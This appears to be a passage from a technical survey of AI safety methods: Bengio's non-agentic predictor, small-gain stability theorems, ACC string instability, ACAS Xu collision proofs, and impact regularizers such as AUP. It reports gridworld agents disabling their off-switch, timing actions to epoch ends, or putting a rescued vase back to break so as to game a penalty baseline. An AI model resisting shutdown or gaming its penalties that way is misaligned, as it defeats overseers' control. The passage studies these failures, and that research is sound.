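All this assumes the predictor answers the conditional questions honestly. Bengio and colleagues show how much influence a predictor could have while remaining accurate, using an example in which a marker moves one place left or right at each step. The marker's chance of moving right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor that always forecast ¾ would move the marker about 50 places to the right in 100 steps.

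Their safeguard is *consequence invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Formally, training must treat futures alike if the past gives no reason to tell them apart. A predictor that fully had this property would have to treat left and right symmetrically. It could not steer the marker to a chosen place on the right from wherever it started, because it would have to pull equally towards the mirror image of that place on the left. They note that it could still steer towards the centre, which is its own mirror image.

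An obvious objection is that a capable system might become goal-directed by accident, even if training never rewards it for influencing anything. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that predictors which make exactly those errors are rare. They sort predictors into bands by training loss and prove that

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

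R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot illustrates how small R could be. To allow severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

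That figure depends almost entirely on assuming independence. If one flaw in a predictor's understanding of mental illness made it misjudge every such message, the share would equal the flaw's frequency. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But they can't calculate C or R directly, and they say that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but could not prove it. The theorem therefore reduces the question of safety to two narrower questions, which it doesn't answer.

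Bengio and colleagues answer another objection, about feedback, by saying that the results of published forecasts never enter the training run that produced the forecasts. But those results may enter a later run as ordinary data, so something like Perdomo's retraining loop can return over several generations. A predictor that treats its published forecasts as causes can better detect this than the bank's default model, but only if it answers the conditional questions accurately.

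Answers that are each safe can also be unsafe in total, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of 1,000 forecasts raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well below α, and the effects add. The odds then rise by a factor of about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Their argument therefore requires a separate assumption about the whole series of answers.

Withholding an answer isn't always safe either. If the system publishes a forecast for every bank but one, depositors at that bank may take the silence as a warning. "No prediction" is also one of the system's possible messages, and its meaning depends on when people have come to expect it. Bengio and colleagues assume that giving no answer is the cautious option and say that cases where it is risky need separate analysis.

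Other critics doubt that the plan will matter in practice. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours in 2026, they argue that it would be less technically solid than it looks on paper and may arrive too late because frontier AI is advancing so fast. Until recently, the biggest practical objection was that people want agents and the Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio said in the interview that the same mathematics can turn the predictor into an agent and keep the guarantees.

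LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the published argument doesn't by itself cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. Honest mistakes matter a great deal for a guardrail. If an agent may take any action with an estimated risk below 5%, and the predictor honestly but wrongly estimates 3% for a disastrous one, the agent will go ahead.

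## Why stable parts can make an unstable whole

An agent and the guardrail that checks it form a loop. The guardrail's estimate determines which actions go ahead, those actions change the world, and both systems then respond to the change. Developers usually test such parts one at a time because testing them together is much harder. Whether good results for the parts carry over to the whole depends on how strongly each part responds to the others, a problem control engineers have studied for decades.

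### Stability of a single part

BIBO stability, which the self-draining tank has and the pumped tank lacks, ignores where a system starts. To combine parts, engineers often use *input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system has this property if, for every starting state and every input,

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖).

- |x(t)| is the distance of the state from its resting point at time t.
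- β is an allowance for a bad start. It is larger the further away the system started, and it shrinks to zero over time.
- ‖u‖ is the peak of the input.
- γ is the gain, here a curve instead of a single number. It is zero for zero input and rises with the size of the input.

For the self-draining tank, which loses 1% of any surplus each minute, β is 0.99^t·|x(0)| and γ is 100 times the peak input. Suppose the tank starts 50 litres too full and the valve never adds or removes more than 0.1 litres a minute. After 100 minutes the surplus is at most 18 + 10 = 28 litres. After a day β is nearly zero, so the surplus is at most about 10 litres. The pumped tank never loses a surplus, so no β that shrinks to zero fits it.

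In an environment with this property, outputs of at most M eventually keep the state within about γ(M), but that limit may be too large to be useful. Engineers usually want the controller to hold the state much closer to its target, and they have to analyse the loop to find out whether it will.

### The small-gain theorem

Take two parts, A and B. A sends its output to B, B sends its output back to A, and an outside disturbance with a peak of d also enters A. Let s be the peak of everything that enters A. If A's gain is g₁ and B's gain is g₂, then A emits at most g₁·s and B returns at most g₁·g₂·s. Therefore

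s ≤ d + g₁·g₂·s.

If g₁·g₂ is less than 1, we can collect the terms in s and divide:

s ≤ d / (1 − g₁·g₂).

This is the simplest case of the *small-gain theorem*, which states that a loop of stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1. (The rearrangement requires s to be finite. In ordinary systems s is finite up to any given time, and because the limit doesn't depend on that time, it holds at every horizon.)

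If the gains are 1.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.9, so each trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance by at most 0.9. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, the signal entering A is at most ten times the disturbance. If the gains are 2 and 0.6, the product is 1.2, and a disturbance can grow by a fifth on each trip, reaching about six times its original size after ten trips and about 9,100 times after fifty.

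Each of these parts is stable by itself, and B is the same in both loops. No test of A alone could show that its gain of 2 is too high, because A would be safe in a loop with a B that had a gain of 0.4. Even a part with a gain of 100 is safe in a loop with one that has a gain of 0.001.

The limit is also sensitive to small errors in the gains. If A's gain is 1.65 instead of 1.5, the product is 0.99 and the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. If it is 1.68, the product exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no limit.

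An output bound on A stops the growth, but possibly at a level nobody wants. Suppose A has a gain of 2 and clips its output at 100, B has a gain of 0.6, and a single push of size 1 enters the loop. If each part responds at its full gain, A reaches its limit after 22 circuits. B then returns 60, which A would double to 120, but clipping keeps A's output at 100. The loop stays at its maximum long after the initial push has ended.

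### Why failing the test proves little

A loop can fail the small-gain test and still be stable. A gain measures only size, so the theorem has to allow for the case where B's reply always adds to the disturbance. In many loops the reply subtracts from it. With gains of 2 and 0.6 and an immediate reply that subtracts, the signal entering A is

s = d − 1.2·s,

so it settles at d/2.2, which is less than half the disturbance. Timing is crucial, however. If the same reply arrives one step late, it corrects for a signal that has already changed. The signal then swings back and forth, and each swing is 20% wider than the last.

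*Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) considers both the size and the timing of each part's response. For linear systems whose rules don't change over time, the loop is stable if, at each frequency, the product of the gains is below 1 or the combined phase shift (how far the responses run ahead or behind, as a share of a cycle) cannot reach half a cycle. A correction that lags by half a cycle pushes in the wrong direction. In one example, the analysis proves a loop stable because one part's gain is high, the opposite of what the small-gain theorem would suggest.

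### A dip that grows along a line of cars

Signals can also grow along a chain, where each part affects the next but not the ones before it. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. A car with ACC is *locally stable* if it returns to the right speed and distance after a small disturbance, provided the car ahead holds a constant speed. A line of such cars is *string stable* if a dip in speed doesn't grow as it passes from car to car.

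Suppose each car in a line follows the one ahead stably but enlarges any dip in speed by 10%, a gain of 1.1. A dip of 1 mph at the front then becomes one of 17 mph after 30 cars. For any given number of cars there is a limit on how large the dip can get, but no single limit holds for lines of every length. A chain like this passes a small-gain test because it contains no loop, even though it can greatly enlarge a signal.

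Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, set out how much stricter string stability is. Near steady driving, a car's acceleration is roughly

a × (change in gap) + b × (change in own speed) + c × (change in the speed of the car ahead).

Local stability requires only that a is positive and b negative, so that the car speeds up when the gap widens and slows down when it is going too fast. String stability also requires

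b² − c² ≥ 2a.

In one simple model, a car aims for a fixed time gap T behind the car ahead and takes time τ to adjust its speed. It is locally stable for any positive T and τ, but string stable only if T is at least twice τ. A car that follows 1.2 seconds behind would therefore have to adjust within 0.6 seconds to be string stable. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial ACC falls short of string stability because manufacturers put comfort and smooth driving first, which makes the cars slow to respond.

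The best-known field tests are reported in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019). The researchers tested seven 2018 car models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car drove at a set series of speeds, the test car followed with ACC switched on, and accurate GPS receivers recorded both. Because the manufacturers' software is secret, the researchers fitted a five-parameter model to each car's behaviour and analysed the model. Every car was string unstable at both its closest and its widest following distance.

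If we leave out a sensor delay of about a second, one full-size sedan at its closest setting is locally stable but not string stable. Its a is 0.052, b is −0.381 and c is 0.338. These have the right signs for local stability, but b² − c² is about 0.03, and string stability would require at least 0.10.

The researchers then had seven of these sedans follow a lead car that slowed from 50 mph to 44 mph. Each sedan braked harder than the one in front of it. The last one dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the system handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a smaller dip, so the models may underestimate the problem.

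That test used only one type of car, at its closest following setting, and the conclusions about the other six come from fitted models. In simulations, the dip usually grew more slowly at the widest setting, but the cars differed a lot. Simulated lines of one SUV lost ACC once they were longer than four vehicles, while lines of a hybrid hatchback kept it up to at least 15. Gunter and colleagues did not compare ACC with human drivers, who are also string unstable, and they caution that ACC might still be better.

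A string-unstable line does not enlarge every disturbance. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that moderately long lines of another unstable car model could damp some disturbances. How much a dip in speed grows depends partly on how fast the speed rises and falls. *NOVA* (2026) calculates that when the rise and fall take 90 seconds, which is typical of jams that form without an obvious cause, each simulated car enlarges the dip by only 0.65%, or 14% over 20 cars.

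Commercial ACC was also string unstable in most other road tests. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a Swedish test of five cars from four manufacturers, in which the ACC took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to react, and a Hungarian test of ten cars. In a drive of almost 500 km on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to be safe when speeds fluctuated. These tests were published by 2021. Newer cars may do better, but *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) still describes commercial systems as "not necessarily string stable".

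A controller can also calm the traffic around it. In a 2018 experiment with 21 cars on a circular track, human drivers produced stop-and-go waves, and one car with a suitable controller largely removed them. In 2023 researchers put 100 controlled cars into real motorway traffic. Korbmacher and colleagues report that a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, improved the flow and reduced stop-and-go waves. Controllers that calm traffic and controllers that disrupt it work within similar limits on speed and braking, and their effect depends on how they respond within those limits.

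Some designers accept that overshoots will grow from car to car and limit the length of the line instead. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) prioritizes small gaps over strict string stability. It simulates lines of 30 cars to find the point at which the cars at the back would have to brake or accelerate harder than they can. This gives a maximum safe length for a particular controller, and a longer line would need a new analysis.

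### When a tighter bound makes things worse

A car at the back of such a line has an output bound, since its brakes can only do so much, and there the bound is a danger. Engineers call it *saturation* when a controller reaches the limit of its output and can't respond any more strongly. In the environment whose state grows by 10% at each step, no controller can bring the state back once it passes 10M. With M set to 1, the equation is

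x_{t+1} = 1.1·x_t + u_t, with |u_t| ≤ 1.

If x is positive, the most a controller can do is emit −1 at every step. Substituting this gives

10 − x_{t+1} = 1.1·(10 − x_t).

The distance from 10 therefore grows by 10% at every step, whether the state is above or below 10. A controller at full strength can bring the state from 9.9 back to zero in 49 steps, but if the state starts at 10.1, it rises to about 20.7 in the same number of steps under the same control, and keeps rising.

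Halving the bound to 0.5 halves the recoverable range, so the controller can no longer bring the state back once it passes 5. The loss is worse if disturbances use up part of the controller's strength. The table assumes either no disturbances or ones that can push the state by up to 0.4 per step in the worst direction.

| Output bound M | Recoverable states, no disturbances | Recoverable states, disturbances up to 0.4 |
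|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 20 | below 16 |
| 1 | below 10 | below 6 |
| 0.5 | below 5 | below 1 |
| 0.3 | below 3 | none |

With disturbances, cutting the bound from 1 to 0.5 removes five sixths of the range.

An engineer can cause this problem by clipping the controller's output as an extra precaution. Suppose the controller emits −0.3 times the state. The loop is then x_{t+1} = 0.8·x_t, which provably returns to zero from any starting point. If the output is clipped at 1, the proof no longer applies, and a state that starts at 10.1 grows without limit. Delay has a similar effect. If a person must approve the first correction and takes seven steps to do so, the state almost doubles before the controller acts, which shrinks the range of recoverable starting states about as much as halving the bound would.

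Whether a tight bound is wise therefore depends on the environment. In the self-draining tank, doing nothing is safe, so a smaller bound M always reduces the worst harm a controller can do. In an environment that needs constant correction, a smaller M only delays the harm from a bad controller, and it permanently reduces the range of situations a good one can recover from.

### Aircraft that turned into a collision

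ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, has a tight output bound. Once a second it gives one of five commands: no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The original design looked up each command in tables that took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 megabytes. The previous command and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

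These networks became a standard test case for neural network verification, and most of the work on them proved open-loop properties, which concern a single run of the network. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network should command a turn. A proof of this doesn't cover where the turn takes the aircraft or what the next network commands a second later.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) explains why aviation's usual solution to this problem doesn't work for neural networks. Engineers normally break an aircraft's safety requirement into exact requirements for each component, then check each component separately. But engineers usually can't write a complete specification for a neural network, because its training examples give the right answer only at isolated points. Clavière and colleagues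 therefore model the networks and both aircraft as one system and calculate which states it can reach.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe under all its intended operating conditions. Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every command exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. A collision meant that the two came within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. The method works backwards from there:

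1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. The first attempt used 1,267,200.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the command in force.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions, rounded to a grid, and keep only the positions where they would have given that command.
4. Repeat until no earlier positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

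If the search runs out of earlier positions for every cell, the rounded system can't cause a collision or fail to prevent one. If the search gets back to 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from ordinary flight to a collision. Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks without rounding and usually found a collision in under a minute.

In one case, the system's own aircraft was flying at about 114 feet a second, and another was approaching from behind at 1,100. They started more than 11 miles apart, and the slower aircraft had already cleared the other's path. The network still commanded a gentle right turn and kept the aircraft turning. Over the next minute it turned almost 90 degrees, back into the other's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other. No command exceeded 3 degrees a second, and without the commands the collision would not have happened.

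Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system has no collisions if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, instead of anywhere from 100 to 1,200. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. It applies to networks that receive rounded inputs, so an operator relying on it would have to add the rounding to the aircraft's software. The method also checked for collisions only once a second. Just below the restricted range, at 964 feet a second, the original networks caused another collision.

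Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters drawn evenly from all the operating conditions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, only about one batch in 14 contained any, and none of those collisions involved a speed near 964 feet a second. Such encounters may be rare in practice, and a system can prevent many more collisions than it causes. But comparing the total number of collisions with and without the system can hide the ones the system causes.

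The networks were an early prototype, and the analysis is now four years old. The 2026 solver by Akinwande and colleagues improved on earlier ones, but such tools still can't handle real autonomous systems. Closed-loop proof is realistic for a small controller with known physics, but far from feasible for a large model acting on a company's computers.

### Certifying the whole from its parts

Another approach is to avoid analysing the whole system at once. If engineers know a gain for every part and how the parts connect, they can calculate a gain for the whole. The rules that Ponomarev sets out for linear systems are short:

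- For parts in a chain, multiply the gains.
- For parts side by side whose outputs add up, add the gains.
- For a loop whose gains multiply to less than 1, the gain from the disturbance to A's output is at most 1/(1/g₁ − g₂).

Suppose two parts in a chain have gains of 0.5 and 3, so the chain has a gain of 1.5. If the chain forms a loop with a part of gain 0.6, the loop has a gain of at most 15. If that loop then becomes one part of a larger loop, the other part must have a gain below 1/15 to pass the test. A part with a gain of 0.05 passes, and the larger loop then has a gain of at most 60. Each step needs only the previous bound and the new part's gain, so the method can handle large systems. But each step also uses a worst-case bound, so the results become more conservative as steps are added, and a large system may fail the test even though it is stable.

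These rules make open-loop verification useful. If a verifier proves that a network's output never exceeds, say, 1.5 times its input, that number is a gain and can be used directly in the calculation. The calculation also needs the gain of everything else in the loop, which the proof doesn't provide.

Stability also does not guarantee safety, which is what most people want, since a stable aircraft can still fly into an obstacle. *On an Abstraction of Lyapunov and Lagrange Stability* (Bin and Angeli, 2025) shows that, at a sufficiently abstract level, safety has the same mathematical form as staying within limits. Theorems about connecting stable parts can therefore also help to show when connecting safe parts produces a safe whole.

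*Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, 2026) studies systems with many safety requirements at once. It starts from the fact that safe parts do not, in general, make a safe whole. In its main example, several mobile robots must avoid obstacles and one another. Each obstacle has a buffer zone that pushes robots outwards, more strongly the deeper they enter. Robots that come too close to each other also push each other apart.

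One robot can push another towards an obstacle. A robot's shortfall is how far it has entered a buffer zone. Wang and colleagues show that each robot's shortfall is at most the largest of four things: a fading effect of its starting state, a gain times another robot's shortfall, an effect of outside disturbances, and a fixed allowance. They prove that the whole group has a similar limit if, for every possible cycle of robots, multiplying a shortfall by all the gains in the cycle makes it smaller. The condition applies only to actual shortfalls, so it doesn't matter how the robots affect one another when they are all well clear of the buffer zones.

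In the simulation with three robots, the push between robots is 0.2 times as strong as the push from obstacles. The formula in the proof then gives a gain of about 0.89 from one robot's shortfall to another's, so the shortfall shrinks with every cycle. Adding a fourth robot with the same settings raises the gain to 1, and the proof no longer applies. The first three robots haven't changed, and each would still avoid obstacles by itself. The four might be safe in practice, but someone would have to weaken the push between them to restore the guarantee.

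The simulation also shows the danger of a weak response. For three robots, the theorem requires obstacles to push back with a strength of more than about 8.7. At a strength of 9, the robots kept their distance from the obstacles and from one another, but at 0.3 they came too close to the obstacles. A robot instructed to move straight at an obstacle at a speed of 0.3 stops where the push back also equals 0.3. At a strength of 9, that point is 0.03 units inside the buffer zone. At a strength of 0.3, it is 1 unit inside, which is past the permitted limit of 0.75 units.

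### Loops that include people

Many of the feedback loops around an AI system run through customers, officials or traders. The selling program and the traders formed such a loop in the Flash Crash, and repeatedly retraining a model on a population that reacts to it forms another. The small-gain calculation helps explain these loops afterwards, but it is much weaker as a guarantee of stability beforehand.

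An engineer can measure how a valve or a motor responds and expect the same response next year, but people's responses change with their mood, what others are doing and what happened last time. Depositors who ignored ten alarming forecasts may rush to withdraw their money after the eleventh. If a company measures its customers' gain as 1.5 in a quiet year and its own system has a gain of 0.6, a 12% rise in the customers' gain is enough to remove the tenfold limit. If people act only once a threshold is crossed, their response may have no finite gain.

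The connections between parts also change. Ponomarev's rules and the theorem of Wang and colleagues both start from a known list of which parts affect which. In an institution, another department can start using a risk score without telling anyone, which can create a loop that is not on the list.

A developer can still allow a margin for how strongly people might respond. If their gain could be as high as 5, the small-gain condition holds as long as the AI system's own gain stays below 0.2. But the figure of 5 is a guess, and a system that responds this weakly will also be slow to correct a problem that is growing on its own.

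## Impact regularization: penalizing consequences instead of outputs

Weak responses and tight output bounds both limit how strongly a system acts, whatever its actions lead to. *Impact regularization* puts the consequences into the agent's objective instead. The agent earns reward for its task but pays a penalty for changing the world more than the task needs. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form:

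reward = task reward − λ × deviation(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is often the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measures how far the actual state is from that baseline, and λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. For the pumped tank, the deviation could be the number of litres above or below what the tank would hold with the valve shut. The penalty would then discourage flooding the room, whether quickly through a huge valve or slowly through a tiny one.

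*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* uses an earlier version, U = u − µR, where u is the task utility, R is the penalty and µ corresponds to λ. Armstrong and Levinstein give u an upper limit but leave R unlimited. If u rose by 1 with every paperclip, a million and one paperclips would outweigh a penalty of a million, but no number of paperclips would be enough if u couldn't exceed 1.

This gives a qualified limit on impact. If u is never negative and doing nothing has no penalty, then doing nothing scores at least 0. Any plan with µR above 1 scores less than 0, so the agent chooses only plans with R ≤ 1/µ. Unlike the control-theory inequality, this limit applies only to an agent that actually maximises U, and R is that agent's own prediction of its impact.

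R also has to capture what people mean by impact. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestions is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. With V for a combination of their values,

R = the largest value of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)| over all combinations V.

They hope that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these quantities. However, this R can stay tiny while everything changes. Suppose the world would end up in one of a million equally likely combinations with the AI off, and in one of a million entirely different ones with it on. R is then one in a million. R also can't exceed 1, so here the penalty does have a ceiling, and µ must be above 1 to outweigh the task. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would keep R from being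 tiny in cases like this example.

### Counting lost options

Later measures depend on what the agent could still do from its new state. Researchers mostly test them in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square.

The simplest such measure is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, averages the loss over all states:

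deviation(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and define

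penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent never pursues these goals, which serve only to measure its abilities.

In this example, a robot crosses a grid with three vases on it and breaks any vase it walks into. If we ignore the robot's position, there are eight states, one for each combination of whole and broken vases. AUP has three auxiliary goals, one for each vase, and each gives a reward of 1 if its vase is whole at the end. The table compares the state after each break with the state just before it.

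| Break | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Second | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

Suppose walking through a vase saves two steps and each step loses the robot a point. With relative reachability, the robot walks around the first vase if λ is above 4. If one vase has already broken by accident, λ must be above 8 to protect the second, and if two have broken, it must be above 16 to protect the third. With a hundred vases, the penalties of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than 1, so the penalty for breaking all of them is larger than the penalty for breaking one, but less than twice as large. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, which might help.

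AUP protects the last vase best in this example, but only because the auxiliary goals involve vases. If the three goals were about the colour of the floor instead, AUP would not protect any vase at any value of λ.

Because the AUP formula takes absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that this can also discourage desirable changes.

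### Compared with what?

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent cause harm that it would otherwise have avoided. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, eaten sushi counted as a deviation, so the agent took the dish off the belt, while an agent with no penalty mostly left it alone.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty at every later step that the vase is intact. Its best plan is to lift the vase off, collect the points and put it back on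 the belt to break.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. But this baseline also removes the incentive to undo real harm. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

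All the inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which would crash if the agent did nothing. Because the baseline includes the crash, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

Turner and colleagues compared several versions in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid.

| Version | Side effects it failed to avoid |
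|---|---|
| No penalty | Pushing a crate into a corner, hitting a person, disabling the off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Disabling the off-switch, putting the vase back |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Disabling the off-switch, blocking a pallet that was no threat to anyone's task |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Putting the vase back |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Disabling the off-switch |
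| AUP, stepwise baseline, no forecasts | Disabling the off-switch |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, with forecasts | None |

They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains. So the baseline and the treatment of gains seem to matter more here than whether the penalty is based on states or goals.

Krakovna and colleagues tested impact penalties in a gridworld where the shortest route pushes a box into a corner. Agents penalized with relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP) took the longer, safe route with every baseline. Agents penalized only for losing the ability to return to the baseline state failed with every baseline. For each test, the researchers chose the penalty weight λ from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a score for the designer's true preferences that the agent couldn't see. The results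 show that a good λ existed, but a designer without such a score would have more trouble finding it.

### Many small steps

The stepwise baseline measures only the effect of the latest action. A rule that no step may change the pumped tank's level by more than 1 litre therefore still allows the tank to spill after five hours, as the output bound did, even though this rule limits the water level directly.

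Under a stepwise penalty, an agent can keep increasing its impact if each step earns more than the penalty deducts. If every litre of water earns 2 points and the penalty deducts 1, the agent keeps adding water for as long as it can. To limit the total, the accumulated penalties must count against something that is itself limited.

Turner's original 2018 version of AUP, in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, does this. The task utility u lies between 0 and 1, and a plan's score is

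u − (sum of the penalties for each action) / (N × unit).

The unit is the penalty for a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and N is the number of units the agent may use. If the penalties add up to more than N units, the score is negative and the agent does nothing. Past penalties count against later actions. Without that rule, an agent whose button press kept failing could start each new plan with no penalty and keep pressing forever.

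In one of Turner's examples, N is 1, the unit is 0.5, and the agent is 95% sure that people are about to switch it off. Disabling the switch would raise its ability to pursue each auxiliary goal by 0.95, which is a penalty of 1.9 after scaling. The agent could gain at most 1, so it lets people switch it off.

Dividing an action into finer ones can't lower the sum. Suppose an action changes the agent's ability to pursue some goal from q₀ to q₂, and a finer description of the same action passes through q₁. By the triangle inequality,

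|q₂ − q₀| ≤ |q₂ − q₁| + |q₁ − q₀|.

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 by way of 0.6 costs 0.3, the same as going directly. Going by way of 0.9 costs 0.5.

This protection also adds up harmless fluctuations, so dividing time finely enough can give an innocent plan a very large penalty. In a later comment on the forum LessWrong, Turner (posting as TurnTrout) reported a tentative reformulation that removes this effect.

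The sum also covers only one *epoch* (Turner suggests a length such as 100 years) and then resets to zero. The agent gets a new budget each epoch, so no single limit holds over every time horizon. Near the end of an epoch, the calculation covers less of the future, so an agent might wait until then to act or arrange for effects that arrive afterwards. Turner acknowledges these problems. People could respond by committing to switch off any agent that idles for a long time and then starts acting.

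Limiting one agent's impact doesn't limit the combined impact of many agents. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each one indifferent to the others, but call this a patch rather than a principled solution.

### Effects that arrive later

If a worm grows by 10% at each step, a stepwise comparison of the next states counts the release of one copy as a deviation of 1. After that, the worm is part of every baseline, so the agent is never penalized for the 117 copies that exist 50 steps later.

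The usual remedy is a *rollout*, which simulates the future from both states with the agent idle and compares the later states. Turner and colleagues used rollouts of up to nine steps in their gridworlds. For the worm, nine steps would raise the count only to 2.4 copies. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps but give each one less weight than the one before. With a discount of 1% per step, a difference 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one.

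The off-switch gridworld shows what can go wrong without rollouts. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so it seems to lose only 1 point by waiting. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with actually being off, it would be about 250 at the discount Turner and colleagues used.

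Rollouts can also mislead, because they usually simulate the agent doing nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. It can't prepare to land in the rollout, so an ordinary jump looks like an accident. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

Measures of lost options can account for a threshold if the agent's model of the world includes it. When the tank stands over a server room, the litre that makes it overflow adds much more to the penalty than the litres before it, because ruined servers put many states out of reach. The first 300 litres add almost nothing, since the valve can remove them. The agent can therefore fill the tank to the brim with almost no penalty, and the next small disturbance will flood the room. The penalty includes that risk only if the agent's model also includes the disturbance.

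### Chaos and the choice of λ

In a chaotic environment, a harmless act such as opening a door can count as a huge deviation. Lindner and colleagues conclude that an agent there either does nothing or, if λ is low enough to let it act, may cause serious side effects. They consider this most of a problem when the environment is sensitive to everyday actions such as moving. If it is sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, blocking them does little harm.

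The usable range of λ can disappear. Suppose a harmless plan earns 1 point and has a deviation of d, while a harmful plan earns 2 points and has a deviation of 1. The agent chooses the harmless plan if λ is above 1/(1 − d), since otherwise it prefers the harmful plan, and below 1/d, since otherwise it prefers to do nothing. No value of λ meets both conditions once d reaches 1/2.

| Deviation of the harmless plan (d) | Usable range of λ |
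|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 10 |
| 0.45 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 0.5 or more | none |

Chaos raises d, because harmless actions also lead to large deviations. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. If d is 0.45 and a designer starts with λ at 10 and keeps halving it, the agent does nothing at 10, 5 and 2.5, then chooses the harmful plan at 1.25. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* warns of the same jump, where a million reductions change nothing and the next one is dangerous.

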